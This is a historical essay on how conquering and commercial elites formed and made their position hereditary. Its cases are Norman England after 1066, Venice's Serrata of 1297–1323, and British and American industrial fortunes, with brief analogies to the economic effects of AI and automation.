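On this measure, the king and the 6 richest landholders had 29% in 1086, and the king and the 22 richest had 40%. Grouping the figures by income shows who gained below the top:

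| Annual income from land | 1066 | 1086, held directly from the king | 1086, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king | 12% | 23% | 21% |
| Others with £400 or more | 20 people, 24% | 36 people, 41% | 22 people, 19% |
| £10–£400 | 636 people, 40% | 315 people, 34% | 816 people, 49% |
| Under £10 | about 37,600 people, 25% | about 800 people, 2% | about 6,500 people, 12% |

The king nearly doubled his share. The greatest lords had a smaller net share than their English predecessors, while several hundred middling landholders had a larger one. Small free farmers lost the most. The number of landholders with £1 a year or less fell by about nine-tenths, mainly because the survey now counted them as peasants on someone else's manor. A farmer called Cæfla stayed on his hillside farm on Exmoor as a Norman's tenant, and the farm's value to its lord rose from 12 pence a year to 40.

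The comparison with 1066 is inexact because the commissioners recorded pre-Conquest lords consistently in only two of the seven groups of counties they visited. If many small farmers already owed a lord part of their income, wealth in 1066 was more concentrated than the table shows.

In 1086, about 1,600 English landholders shared only 8% of landed wealth. More than a third of that belonged to bishops, abbots and other clergy, so English laypeople had about 5%. Even these figures overstate the English share, because Baxter and Lewis follow William's laws and count anyone who had lived in England under Edward as English. That includes Osbern fitzOsbern, the bishop of Exeter, a Norman cousin of both Edward and William. Hugh Thomas found that many of the surviving English landholders had not been landed nobles before the Conquest (reported in Terao 2006, a Japanese article on the English under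 William).

England clearly had a new elite in 1086, since most people at the top were outsiders who owed their land to the Conquest. According to the London Review of Books' *The Battle of Hastings, 1066*, a Russian diplomat supposedly told a British one, "You had your 1917 in 1066". Baxter and Lewis would not go that far, because the Normans replaced one landowning elite with another rather than ending rule by landowners.

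### From Hastings to Salisbury

William claimed to be Edward's lawful heir. Under that claim Harold was a usurper, so William could treat anyone who had fought for Harold as a rebel and confiscate their land. Many of the richest English landholders had died at Hastings. Chapter 1 of Garnett's *Conquered England* describes how the invaders then ravaged the countryside and many of the surviving nobles submitted to William at Berkhamsted.

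Many of those who submitted kept their estates at first but lost them after later revolts. Risings broke out in the south-west, the Midlands, the north and the eastern fens between 1067 and 1071, and William confiscated more land after each one. After the northern revolt of 1069, his army burned crops and villages across Yorkshire, where land was worth two-thirds less in 1086 than in 1066. Another rising, led by three earls, failed in 1075. By then, only nine years after Hastings, the native ruling class had lost almost everything, according to *The Transfer of Title*. Normans were still settling parts of the north in 1086, however.

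The Normans were few, so they built castles from which a small garrison could control a town and the country around it. In 1068 alone William founded castles at Warwick, Nottingham, York, Lincoln, Huntingdon and Cambridge. He often gave his leading followers compact blocks of land on the coasts and borders, where they could guard against attack, and more scattered estates elsewhere. Terao notes that the Normans also relied on English people to collect their rents, and that those people wanted Norman protection in return.

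Historians disagree about how orderly the redistribution of land was. Sometimes William gave a follower all the lands of one English lord. David Roffe thinks the transfer was comprehensive and efficient because it preserved part of the old structure of lordship, according to Reviews in History's *Domesday*. Robin Fleming argues that only about a tenth of the new lordships came from grants of a single lord's lands, and that barons also seized land for themselves. Baxter and Lewis find just 26 lay tenants-in-chief who got half or more of their land from a single English predecessor, which supports Fleming's view that most old estates were broken up. But the men who most often witnessed William's charters generally got the most land, so he probably controlled the largest grants himself.

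William divided 90% of landed wealth, including the share he kept, among about 150 people. Baxter and Lewis point out that, according to the psychologist Robin Dunbar, this is also roughly how many relationships a person can maintain. The match may be a coincidence, since the number depends on the cut-off used. A cut-off of 87% gives about 120 people, and one of 94% gives about 200.

William also needed soldiers. Most of his army were mercenaries and adventurers who expected pay, plunder and land (Leon 2018, *Feudalism, Collaboration and Path Dependence in England's Political Development*). He granted land in return for military service, which rewarded them and let him raise an army at short notice without paying for a permanent one. His barons granted some of their land to knights on similar terms. English landholders had owed military service too, and historians have argued since the 1890s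 about how much of this system was new.

The new landholders took over local government at the same time. Under Edward, powerful earls each governed several counties, and the sheriffs below them were fairly modest landholders. William distrusted earls, appointed fewer of them and relied on sheriffs, most of whom were now major barons.

On 1 August 1086, as the Domesday survey was ending, every landholder "of any account" came to Salisbury and swore loyalty to the king. *The Acta of William the Conqueror, Domesday Book, the Oath of Salisbury* (Dalton, 2021) reviews what historians think the landholders got in return. James Holt thought they did homage in exchange for a record of their tenure. Sally Harvey argued that the survey turned recent possession into a property right. David Bates thinks that tenure was mostly settled already, and that the book gave people a starting point for discussing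 disputed claims. *How and Why Was Domesday Made?* (Baxter, 2020) takes a view close to Holt's, that barons got what amounted to confirmation charters for land that nobody contested. On any of these views, the king's records now listed land that the Normans had taken by force as theirs.

### Buying support by admitting new members

William's successors faced frequent revolts by the barons and needed help to defeat them. Leon argues that this need widened the elite, because kings gave rights to the people who helped them fight rebels. Acemoglu and Robinson instead explain the extension of the vote as a concession to people who might revolt.

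These rights included access to royal courts, enforceable contracts and protection of property. A king can deny them to outsiders, but one member's use of a court takes little away from the others. Let *R* be the total value of the rights, *n* the number of members including the king, and λ the extent to which members use up one another's benefits, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then

benefit to each member = *R* × (1 − λ + λ / *n*)

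Suppose *R* is £1,000 and λ is 0.5. The king needs one helper for every four existing members, and each helper would accept a wage of £1.

| Size of elite | Helpers needed | Cost to the king of paying wages | Cost to the king of admitting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | £1 | £25 |
| 20 | 5 | £5 | £5 |
| 200 | 50 | £50 | 50 pence |

In the model, a king with a large elite rewards people by admitting them to it instead of paying wages, as a king with a small elite does. Admission costs him almost nothing and is worth over £500 to each newcomer, and each one makes the next cheaper. In peaceful years the king attacks his barons and expels some of them, so small elites shrink. Large elites grow only if revolts are frequent enough.

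Leon thinks the Conquest moved England from a small elite to a large one by replacing four earls with about 200 barons. Henry I, who ruled from 1100 to 1135, promoted "new men" over the heads of older families. Henry II used other new men to defeat a great revolt in 1173, then gave more people the protection of the royal courts. Leon interprets Magna Carta, the charter of rights that King John issued in 1215, partly as a bid for allies outside the baronage. Normandy, which usually had the same ruler as England, had only about 40 great vassals, and Leon finds no sign that their number grew.

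The weakest part of the argument is the jump from 4 to 200, because it compares earls with barons. By Baxter and Lewis's figures, 86 landholders besides the king had £100 a year or more in 1066. In 1086 there were 122 if the count includes everything they held from the king, or 117 net. An increase of about 40% hardly seems enough to change a country's course. The comparison with Normandy is also uncertain, since most Norman records have not survived.

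Some of the new men also came from families that were already wealthy. One of Leon's main examples is Aubrey de Vere, an official of Henry I whose descendants were earls of Oxford for more than four centuries, but Aubrey's father held land worth £278 a year in 1086. Magna Carta fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory at least as well as Leon's, because rebel barons forced it on John. Leon still seems right on the basic point that kings who depended on other people to fight for them could not keep the benefits of conquest to themselves.

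### The slower development of secure inheritance

| Stage | Date | Years after 1066 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Mostly complete by 1075, and nearly everywhere by 1086 | 9–20 |
| Conversion | At the same time as enrichment | 0–20 |
| Closure | Against the English elite by about 1075; never complete against other newcomers | 9 for the English |
| Persistence | First heirs by the 1070s; secure inheritance between 1153 and 1215 | 87–149 for secure inheritance |

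The Normans won power by force and used it to take England's wealth, so they needed no extra time to turn wealth into power. The new elite was only partly closed, because later kings kept promoting outsiders into it. In Pareto's terms, the elite renewed itself gradually, which may have helped it to last.

The new families were not secure at first. William fitzOsbern, one of the king's closest companions, had a great block of estates by 1070. He died in 1071, and his son joined the revolt of 1075 and lost the estates. Even the king's half-brother Odo, Bishop of Bayeux, spent the last years of the reign in prison while royal officials ran his lands.

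Inheritance depended on the king. When a tenant-in-chief died, the land went back to the Crown until the heir had agreed a price for it. Domesday Book was arranged by county and then by tenant-in-chief, which helped officials collect this money. About a third of Henry I's income came from such payments and related rights, including control of underage heirs and of church lands without a bishop or abbot.

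Garnett argues in *Conquered England* that, because of this dependence on the king, a disputed succession to the throne put every landholder's title in doubt. He dates the first serious attempt at a remedy to 1153, when King Stephen's opponents agreed terms for the next succession. In 1176 Henry II ordered that the heirs of free tenants should keep possession of their land. But in 1205 King John still charged Nicholas de Stuteville 10,000 marks, about £6,700, for an inheritance. Magna Carta limited the charge to £100 for a whole barony. By then the great-great-grandchildren of the men who fought at Hastings held the land, and Norman surnames remained unusually common among England's privileged for centuries afterwards.

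## Venice, 1032–1400: merchants who made their power hereditary

The merchants of Venice earned their wealth over about three centuries, whereas the Normans took England's by force. Growth first made many Venetians rich and opened up the government, then made a few of them very rich, and those few made their position hereditary. This is the historical case closest in form to the argument about AI. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) sets out this account of Venice and tests it with records of council seats, trading contracts and marriages.

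### How trade opened the government

Venice stood in a lagoon with little farmland and lived by carrying goods between western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean. Venetians elected their ruler, the doge, but between 810 and 1032 every doge was related to another doge, and most came from three dynasties.

In the 960s the Byzantine Empire retook Crete and Cyprus, which opened the eastern sea lanes to Christian ships. New merchant families soon appeared. Prominent citizens endorsed the doge's documents to show that they had gained high social standing, and the number of endorsers rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. On average, 59% of the legible names in three such documents belonged to families that no earlier Venetian document mentions.

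In 1026 Domenico Flabanico, a rich silk merchant, led a revolt against Doge Otto Orseolo, who had given the top church posts to his brothers. Flabanico became doge in 1032. From then on doges could not appoint their successors, and they had to follow the decisions of two judges. Neither rule was new, but the merchant doges respected both. Only one more dynasty of doges appeared in the next three centuries.

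Trade grew faster after 1082, when a Byzantine emperor who needed Venice's navy gave its merchants duty-free access to 23 ports. In 1171 a later emperor seized 10,000 Venetians and held them for ransom. Doge Vitale Michiel II led a fleet to free them but failed, and a mob murdered him in May 1172. The leading merchants then created the Great Council, an elected parliament, although COVE's *The Serrata of the Great Council* dates it to 1142. By 1192 a doge could do almost nothing without the approval of his councillors, whom the Great Council elected. But the reform also reduced the popular assembly's part in choosing the doge, so it didn't make Venice a democracy.

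### Trading without capital

A good voyage to Constantinople and back took about four months and could more than double the money invested in it, but storms, pirates or a late arrival could wipe out the investment. Few people could afford a cargo, but the colleganza, a contract for a single voyage, let people with no money take part. In its simplest form, an investor stayed in Venice, provided all the capital and took 75% of the profit, and a merchant who sailed with the goods took the other 25%. The investor bore any loss but could lose no more than the stake. This limited liability makes the colleganza an ancestor of the joint-stock company.

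In August 1199, for example, Zaccaria Stagnario received 300 pounds of Venetian pennies from Giovanni Agadi to trade in Constantinople. If he doubled the money, he would keep 75 pounds without having invested any money of his own. Stagnario's grandfather had been a slave. By 1207 Stagnario was a councillor to the Venetian governor in Constantinople and was financing other people's voyages.

He had moved there after 1204, when Venetians and other crusaders captured the city and Venice acquired colonies across the Aegean and beyond. Governing a colony paid very well, and officials usually traded on the side, so the families who held political office now had more reason to keep others out.

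### Why close the council, and then enlarge it?

Puga and Trefler's model divides Venetians into three groups. The rich finance several voyages each and sit on the council. The middling finance one voyage of their own, and their children become rich if it succeeds and poor if it fails. The poor work as craftsmen or sail with other people's goods.

Council members share the profits of office, so they would gain by making their seats hereditary. This would harm the middling group, who hope to get in and might revolt. Let *H* be the rich share of the population, *M* the middling share, and *f* the fighting strength of one council member relative to one outsider. It is above 1 because members control the state's forces. They can safely close the council once

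*f* × *H* ≥ *M*

Suppose *f* is 4. If 5% of people are rich and 35% are middling, the rebels win, because 4 × 5 is less than 35. Successful voyages gradually move people from the middle to the top. Once 8% are rich and 32% are middling, the council can close.

Outsiders still get rich from trade after that, and they start financing voyages too. Eventually there are so many investors that they must compete for people willing to sail. The travellers demand a larger share, and the investors' profits fall. Council members now want to ban everyone else from investing in overseas trade, but such a ban hurts the poor as well as the middling. If *N* is the members' share of the population, they must be strong enough to defeat everybody else:

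*f* × *N* ≥ 1 − *N*, which means *N* ≥ 1 / (1 + *f*)

With *f* at 4, they need 20% of the population but have only 8%, so they admit some of the newly rich, who would otherwise be their main competitors and could help a revolt succeed. The new members get hereditary seats and a share of the profits of office, and the enlarged council then shuts everyone else out of the trade.

The model therefore predicts a closed council, then an enlargement, then restrictions on trade. Venice had all three in roughly that order, but this is weak evidence on its own, because Puga and Trefler chose the version of the model that fit the history. The model is more useful for showing what the outcome depended on. If *f* were 99 instead of 4, the elite would need only 1% of the population on its side. Automated policing could have that effect. Automated ships would also have spared the rich from competing for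 sailors and deprived the poor of their chance to rise.

### How seats became hereditary

The Great Council recorded its members each year, and many of the lists survive. Puga and Trefler took 8,178 names from the lists for 1261–96 and grouped them into families. In the first three surviving sessions, 162 families had seats, and 21 of those families held half the seats. By 1293–96, 47 of the 162 had no seats. Fifty new families, most of them involved in overseas trade, held 13% of the seats. The Falier family, which had provided two doges, fell from 6th place to 17th.

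Puga and Trefler conclude that new merchants were eroding the power of the great families, which gave those families a motive to close the council. The lists clearly show turnover, but they are weaker evidence that the great families were declining. Families picked for having the most seats in one period will tend to have fewer in the next, even if their power hasn't changed. The older families still held 87% of the seats.

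In October 1286 the council considered a bill to restrict membership to men whose fathers or earlier paternal ancestors had sat on Venice's councils, with exceptions only by special vote. It lost by 82 votes to 48. Three other motions to change the rules failed between 1286 and 1296. The law that passed on 28 February 1297 began what historians call the Serrata, or closure, but it did not mention ancestry. The later laws, which Kohl (2014) collected in *The Serrata of the Greater Council of Venice, 1282-1323*, gradually tightened the rules.

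| Year | Rule for entering the Great Council |
|---|---|
| 1297 | Anyone who sat in the previous four years needs 12 votes from the Council of Forty, which older families controlled; others need a nomination as well |
| 1300 | A "new man" needs a majority of the Forty before anyone can nominate him |
| 1307 | He needs 25 of the Forty and five of the doge's six councillors |
| 1310 | He needs 30 of the Forty, the five councillors and a majority of the Great Council |
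| 1315 | The majority of the Great Council becomes two-thirds |
| 1319 | A lottery among registered candidates replaces nomination, and those who lose can enter at 25 |
| 1323 | Candidates must prove from official registers that a father or grandfather qualified them |

Meanwhile, the council grew from an average of 415 members in 1261–96 to about 950 by 1323. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none in 1293–96, and 76 of those appear in no earlier surviving list, going back to 1261. Most of the newcomers had arrived by 1310.

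Some Venetians resisted. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 companions got into the council chamber, apparently intending to kill several members, and the authorities executed them that night. A larger revolt in June 1310 failed after a defector gave it away and a storm cut communications between two groups of rebels. Within a month the council had set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels' supporters. A few powerful families controlled the Ten, which had its own police by 1319. This corresponds to an increase in *f* in the model.

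The revolt of 1310 fits the model less well. The model predicts revolts by people who have been left out, but the leaders of this one, Baiamonte Tiepolo, Marco Querini and Badoero Badoer, came from inside the elite (University of Padua, *Lesson 20, held on December 01, 2022*). Historians disagree about whether the rebels were fighting the Serrata or pursuing private quarrels.

### Shutting commoners out of the best trade

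Silk, spices, bullion and other valuable cargoes travelled by galley, because galleys were fast and could defend themselves. Private owners ran most of them until the 1320s. Between 1321 and 1329 the state switched to its own galleys. It chose the routes and sailing dates, then auctioned each ship for the voyage, and only nobles could bid. The system became permanent on the route to Constantinople and the Black Sea in 1329 and spread to the western Mediterranean in 1331.

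A law of 1324 also forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which kept poorer people out of the most profitable trade. The state enforced it for less than a year at first, then again from 1331 to 1338. The law was also meant to prevent tax evasion. Rules that protect established firms often have a respectable purpose too, which makes them hard to judge. The laws that AI companies seek today are hard to judge for the same reason.

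To find out whether commoners had disappeared from the trade, Puga and Trefler read 2,833 commercial documents and identified 381 colleganza contracts from 1073–1342. They counted merchants as commoners if nobody from their family appeared on the council between 1261 and 1323.

| Period | Surviving contracts | Share involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1261 | 266 | 46% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
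| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

No contracts survive from 1262–1309. The fall in commoners' participation after 1323 is also less certain than it looks, because all 34 later contracts come from one notary, Felice de Merlis. Commoners appear in 7 of his 44 contracts from 1317–23 and in 1 of the 34 afterwards. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce such a drop about one time in 16. The auction rules are stronger evidence, because they excluded commoners by law. Commoners kept trading on less profitable routes, mostly in bulk goods.

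### The leading clans and the poor nobles

At first many noble families shared in the galley trade, because even the richest could not afford a galley alone. By the early 1400s one ship's cargo was often worth more than 150,000 ducats. After 1380 two-thirds of noble families still took part, but 30 people from 17 families owned 38% of the shares between 1495 and 1529. They could also fix prices. In 1506 Michiel da Lezze told his son, who was running a galley, to join the other operators in forcing down the price of wool in Valencia. In Venice the operators colluded again to push the price up.

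Families raised much of the money through marriage alliances. Puga and Trefler used 6,959 marriages among nobles from 1400–1599 to measure how well connected each family was. Each family's score is proportional to

the sum, over all other families, of (marriages with that family × that family's score)

so marrying into a well-connected family counts for more. Every family in the top tenth in the 1400s had been in the top quarter by council seats before the Serrata. None of the families admitted during the Serrata became important in the network. The same families led in the 1500s as in the 1400s.

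Part of this persistence may reflect clan size, since a clan with many branches would fill more seats and hold more weddings in any century, whether or not its members were unusually rich. The scores match families' ranking in a 1379 wealth assessment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74, but large clans probably ranked higher there too. The twelve families most active in the galley trade around 1500 were all in the top tenth, so the leading clans were rich as well as large.

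A hereditary seat did not guarantee wealth. Plague in 1348 and wars with Genoa until 1380 ruined many nobles, and the historian Donald Queller thinks most nobles were poor. Poor nobles still had votes, and they used them to reserve government jobs for themselves. This required a strict definition of who was noble. A law of 1367 excluded illegitimate sons, a law of 1414 required written lists of eligible boys, and a law of 1422 excluded sons whose mothers were of "low or vile condition".

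Puga and Trefler argue that this is how Venice became a society of fixed ranks by about 1400. The richest nobles would have preferred a looser definition of nobility, since they liked to give jobs to non-noble relatives. The poorest members of an elite may therefore be the strictest about who can join, because membership is the main thing they have.

### Whether the Serrata was really a closure

The Serrata has probably attracted more writing than any other subject in medieval Venetian history, according to Orlando's *Justifying the Serrata* (2021). Some historians emphasise that the council grew. Frederic Lane called his 1971 essay *The enlargement of the great council of Venice*. A lecture at the University of Padua presents the reform of 1297 as a response to the war with Genoa, and argues that in a crisis Venetians widened participation instead of concentrating power. COVE treats it as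 a settlement after riots in 1266 and 1275, at a time when Florence was setting up a guild-based government and Padua and Ferrara were choosing single rulers. Stanley Chojnacki argued that there was no sharp break, because new families kept entering for seven or eight decades after 1297.

Puga and Trefler accept that the council grew, but see this as a concession needed to close it. They answer Chojnacki by citing Guido Ruggiero, who pointed out that many new families entered in the first few years and very few after 1310, a pattern hidden by averaging over the whole period. The main exception came in 1381, when Venice ennobled families who had made large contributions to the war against Genoa. The share of families losing their last seat also fell, from about 1.2% a year before the Serrata to 0.14% a year between 1323 and 1500.

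Reinhold Mueller, who edited Kohl's laws for Knapton, Law and Smith (2014), *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance*, found that a list of officials who supervised the city's trades also points to a break. Until 1317, generally one official in three came from a small, little-known family. From 1323 until the list ends in 1330, only one such name appears.

The two readings mostly describe different years. The law of 1297 probably let in more people than it kept out, and many who voted for it may have been thinking about the war. By 1323 the council was hereditary. It isn't clear that anyone planned the whole sequence. The 48 votes in 1286 show that some members already wanted hereditary membership, but the laws look more like a series of small restrictions, each easy for existing members to accept.

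### Slow enrichment and fast closure

| Stage | Date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | From the 960s, with the greatest fortunes after 1204 | More than 300 years before the Serrata |
| Conversion | First limits on the doge in 1032; firm control by 1192 | About 60 years to the first limits, over 200 to control |
| Closure | The council, 1297–1323; the best trade, 1321–31 | About 35 years |
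| Persistence | From 1323 | Over 200 years for the leading clans |

Venice's merchants were already an oligarchy by 1200, and the law of 1323 made them a hereditary aristocracy. They had taken centuries to get rich because their trade depended on yearly sailings and on wars and treaties they only partly controlled. Closing the council mainly required votes in a body they already dominated, along with enough force to put down a few revolts. By 1290, trade had been bringing new families into government for three centuries, and a Venetian would have had little reason to expect that this would almost stop within 35 years.

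The families who benefited most lasted far longer than the galley trade. The Contarini, who held the second-most council seats in the 1260s, provided five doges between 1623 and 1684.

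## Industrial fortunes in Britain and the United States, 1780–1940

Venetian merchants took about three centuries to build the fortunes that their families then protected by law. Factories and railways made people rich much faster. By about 1900, 35 years after the Civil War ended, industrialists and financiers held most of the largest fortunes in the United States. In Britain, which industrialised first, most of the very rich were still landowners almost a century after the first cotton mills opened. Neither country's industrial elite managed to keep newcomers out.

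### When landowners lost their lead in Britain

The best evidence comes from probate, the legal process that values a dead person's property. The historian W. D. Rubinstein used it to count Britain's very rich, and *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) reports his results. Landowners made up 95% of the 189 people who died worth more than £1 million between 1809 and 1858, but 7% of the 273 who did so between 1900 and 1939. Rubinstein thought landowners stopped being a majority of the very rich around 1880.

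The first figure is partly an estimate because probate values left out land until 1894, so historians have to value the estates from records of acreage and rent. Counting only personal property, just nine people left £1 million or more between 1809 and 1839, according to a London Review of Books review of Rubinstein's directory of the rich. But the landowners' lead was so large that errors in valuing land are unlikely to explain it. Even in the 1870s, about 7,500 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to The New York Review of Books.

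Probates record people's wealth at death, which they may have made decades earlier. Lindert (1986), in *Unequal English Wealth since 1670*, corrected for this by weighting each probate to represent living people of the same age, sex, occupation and region. The average landed gentleman had more than three times the wealth of the average merchant or industrialist in 1810, and 16% less in 1875. The average wealth of merchants and industrialists therefore grew by about 2% a year relative to that of the gentlemen. If both groups had earned 5% on their wealth and had no other income, the merchants and industrialists would have had to save a share of their income 40 percentage points higher than the gentlemen did. It is more likely that they also earned higher returns and that new people kept joining the group.

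Landowners got richer too. Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878 as the population grew, then fell by 27% over the next three decades. Lindert finds that between 1740 and 1873 merchants and titled landowners grew richer relative to shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers. For most of the 19th century, then, Britain's industrialists joined the old elite at the top rather than replacing it.

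### Stagnant wages and rising profits

In a 2009 article on "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The rate of profit doubled, and profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of both landowners and workers. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

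Allen argues that new technology created a great demand for capital when capital was scarce. Profits rose, and capitalists saved much of them. By the middle of the century they had built so many factories and railways that they had to compete for workers, so wages caught up. Fully automated factories would not need workers, so the end of Engels' pause is poor evidence that wages would recover after full automation.

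The size of the pause in wage growth is uncertain, because Gregory Clark's estimates show larger gains for workers before 1840 than the series Allen used does. Either way, the owners of successful firms had several decades of high profits to reinvest, and Parliament charged them no income tax between 1816 and 1842.

### Why landowners did not build the factories

Landowners had most of the money in 1780, but few came to own the new industries. In François Crouzet's sample of founders of large industrial firms, 2.3% came from the peerage and gentry and 85% from the middle class. Landowners who had coal or a good site for a mill usually leased it to someone else.

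Doepke and Zilibotti argue that the two classes had learned different habits. In their model, parents care about their children's happiness and choose how much effort to spend teaching them patience, hard work or the enjoyment of leisure. Patience is worth most to people whose income comes late in life. An artisan spent years as an apprentice and then as a travelling journeyman before earning a master's income, while a landowner could expect about the same rent at 25 as at 55.

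A simplified version shows the incentive. Let *B* be the weight that a person gives to later life, and 1 − *B* the weight given to youth:

lifetime satisfaction = (1 − *B*) × satisfaction when young + *B* × satisfaction when old

Raising *B*, the measure of patience, by 0.1 adds a tenth of the difference between satisfaction when old and satisfaction when young. If satisfaction depends on the logarithm of spending, and an artisan can spend £50 a year when young and £200 when old, the extra patience benefits the artisan as much as spending 15% more throughout life. It doesn't benefit a landowner who spends £1,000 a year at both ages. Patient children also choose careers that reward patience, so the difference between the classes grows with each generation.

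The argument holds only if credit markets work poorly. If apprentices could borrow against the income they would later earn as masters, they would spend evenly throughout life, and patience would give them no special advantage.

For centuries, artisans' and merchants' greater inclination to save hardly mattered because there were few good investments. Machinery then made saving very profitable, and they could start small because early factories needed little capital and grew mostly by reinvesting their profits. The same model predicts that the founders' heirs, with inherited money and less need to work, will acquire a taste for leisure. Consistent with this, Tom Nicholas's study of 1,149 British business leaders found that third-generation owners built up wealth more slowly than founders.

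Some other explanations for why landowners fell behind don't fit the evidence. Rents rose for most of the period, so a fall in the value of land was not the cause. Lack of industrial skill is also a weak explanation, because 22% of the industrialists' fathers were farmers. Nor were landowning families too busy running their estates. Younger sons inherited no estate to run, yet none of the Cambridge graduates on record, most of whom came from landowning families, went into business or banking before 1850.

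Snobbery is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A gentleman who went into trade risked losing his friends' respect, and perhaps his access to public office. Doepke and Zilibotti accept that this risk would produce much the same behaviour as a taste for leisure. Their best reply is that landowners also bought few government bonds and little East India Company stock, and instead mortgaged their land to pay for their spending. Buying a bond required no work and carried little stigma. This supports the claim that landowners were less thrifty, but it doesn't show that parents taught attitudes to thrift in the way the model describes.

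Trammell and Patel predict that thrifty families will eventually own most of an automated economy. In Britain, thrifty outsiders overtook a rich elite, but they did it by founding firms and working in them, a route that automation might close.

### Parliament, titles and government jobs

Industrialists won a major change in the law well before they dominated Parliament. In 1846, after a long campaign by manufacturers, a Parliament made up mostly of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain. The landowners lost less than they had feared, since rents kept rising for another thirty years.

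Businessmen had sat in the Commons before 1832, often after buying a country estate or control of a tiny constituency. Davey (2012), in *Businessmen in the British Parliament, 1832-1886*, finds that those elected after the first Reform Act had bought neither and were critical of aristocratic rule. Landowners and their relatives kept a majority in the Commons until the 1880s, when further reforms extended the vote to farm labourers and redrew the constituencies.

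The House of Lords was slower to admit industrialists, though it was never closed. *The New Peerage* (McCahill and Wasson, 2003) shows that kings created peers much faster after 1782, and that some of the new peers came from fairly humble backgrounds. Few had made their money in manufacturing. In 1856 Edward Strutt, from a cotton-spinning family, became one of the first peers whose wealth came from manufacturing. After 1885 a new peer no longer needed to own an estate, according to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022). Ralph Pumphrey calculated in 1959 that about a third of the roughly 200 people who entered the peerage between 1886 and 1914 had made their money in industry and commerce.

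By then a seat in the Lords carried less power, and in 1911 the Parliament Act took away the chamber's veto over most laws. Lloyd George's government still sold titles, reportedly charging £50,000 or more for a peerage. A scandal led Parliament to ban the trade in 1925.

Aristocrats also lost their hold on government jobs. The economist Douglas Allen (2009), in *A theory of the pre-modern British aristocracy*, argues that aristocrats had been efficient for their time because the Crown could trust them. They had put their wealth into what he calls "hostage capital", things that would lose much of their value if they were disgraced, such as great houses far from London and a position in society. This differs from the usual account, summarised in Panickssery's *Aristocracy and Hostage Capital*, in which well-connected incompetents filled these posts until enlightened reformers created a professional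 civil service.

An official in this position has no reason to cheat as long as

chance of being caught × value of the hostage ≥ gain from cheating

When a minister could not tell a dishonest naval officer from an unlucky one, he was unlikely to catch a cheat. If an official could gain £1,000 by cheating and had a 5% chance of being caught, he needed to have at least £20,000 to lose to be deterred. If the chance was 50%, £2,000 would be enough, and the prospect of losing a salary and pension might deter him. Douglas Allen thinks better measurement and communications during the Industrial Revolution gradually made officials easier to check, so governments no longer needed aristocrats. Britain introduced open examinations for most of its home civil service in 1870 and stopped selling army commissions in 1871.

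The timing is about right, but the theory is hard to test because many odd customs can be explained as ways of tying up wealth. Reformers and middle-class voters were also demanding these jobs for themselves. If he is right, though, the old elite lost its offices because technology made its members unnecessary, much as oil made Kuwait's merchants less necessary to their ruler.

### How rich the aristocrats remained

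Bond and Morton (2023) find no fall in the wealth of Britain's hereditary peers during the farming depression that began in the 1870s, when cheap American grain brought down farm prices and rents. The classic histories date the aristocracy's ruin from that decade. The paper, *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018*, uses the probates of 3,074 peers, about three-quarters of all who died in those years. Their wealth began to fall with those who inherited their titles after about 1922, who mostly died from the 1930s onwards.

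Even then, most peers stayed rich. Over the whole period the average peer left about £12 million in 2018 prices, and the typical peer was a millionaire in every decade. In most years, the average peer was several times as rich as the average member of the wealthiest 1% of Britons. The top 1%'s share of wealth fell from 73% in the 1890s to 20% in the 1990s, according to Cummins, an economic historian who analysed every English probate from the period. Peers lost ground along with other rich people, perhaps somewhat faster.

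*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* finds that businessmen with recent titles were much richer than landed peers. Their wealth kept the average up between the wars and hid some of the aristocracy's decline, so the paper dates serious decline from the Second World War. The wealth gap between the two groups later disappeared.

These studies exclude settled land, meaning estates tied up legally so that the heir could not freely sell them. Most great estates were of this kind, so it is not surprising that peers' measured wealth didn't follow land prices. Bond and Morton reply that income from the estates ended up in the owners' personal fortunes. That is true, but if a family's land lost half its value, the loss could take decades to show up in those fortunes. The evidence that peers had plenty of other assets is stronger than the evidence that the farming depression did them little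 harm. Rothery's study of gentry probates in three counties also describes landowners adapting successfully after 1870.

### American fortunes after 1865

To compare the very rich across time, DeLong (1998) counts a past American as a "billionaire" if their wealth was at least 20,000 times the average worker's annual output, which is what a billion dollars equaled when he wrote *Robber Barons*.

| Year | "Billionaires" in the United States |
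|---|---|
| 1865 | 2 at most |
| 1900 | 22 |
| 1918 | 30 |
| 1925 | 32 |
| 1957 | 16 |

Of the 22 in 1900, nine had made their money in railways and five in finance, mostly railway finance. Only three of the 22 had inherited their money. Builders had laid some 200,000 miles of track by then, and the railways created a national market that other industries could supply. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870 and controlled about 90% of American oil refining within roughly a decade. Andrew Carnegie opened his first large steelworks in 1875 and sold his company to the banker J. P. Morgan in 1901, receiving about $225 million.

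*Great Fortunes of the Gilded Age* (Rockoff 2008) connects many of these fortunes to continuous-flow production, in which raw materials moved steadily through a factory instead of in batches. This cut costs so sharply that the first firm to build on a large scale could undersell everyone else. Carnegie and the Chicago meat packers worked this way. Rockoff also examined a newspaper's list of 4,050 millionaires in 1892, who were much less rich than DeLong's billionaires. About 25% had made their money in manufacturing and 20% had inherited it. Of those with a second source of wealth, just over half had added to their fortunes through finance and real estate.

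This elite was newer in some cities than in others. Inheritance was the second most common source of wealth among Boston's 216 millionaires, close behind real estate. In Chicago, inheritance accounted for only 7 of 280 millionaires.

Estimates of wealth concentration are rough because there was no income tax to provide data. In Massachusetts, the richest 1% of households headed by men held 27% of taxable wealth in 1870 and 37% in 1900. DeLong suggests the national share peaked at about 45% around 1900, but the first estimate from federal tax records, for 1916, is 38%. The lower figures seem safer to rely on.

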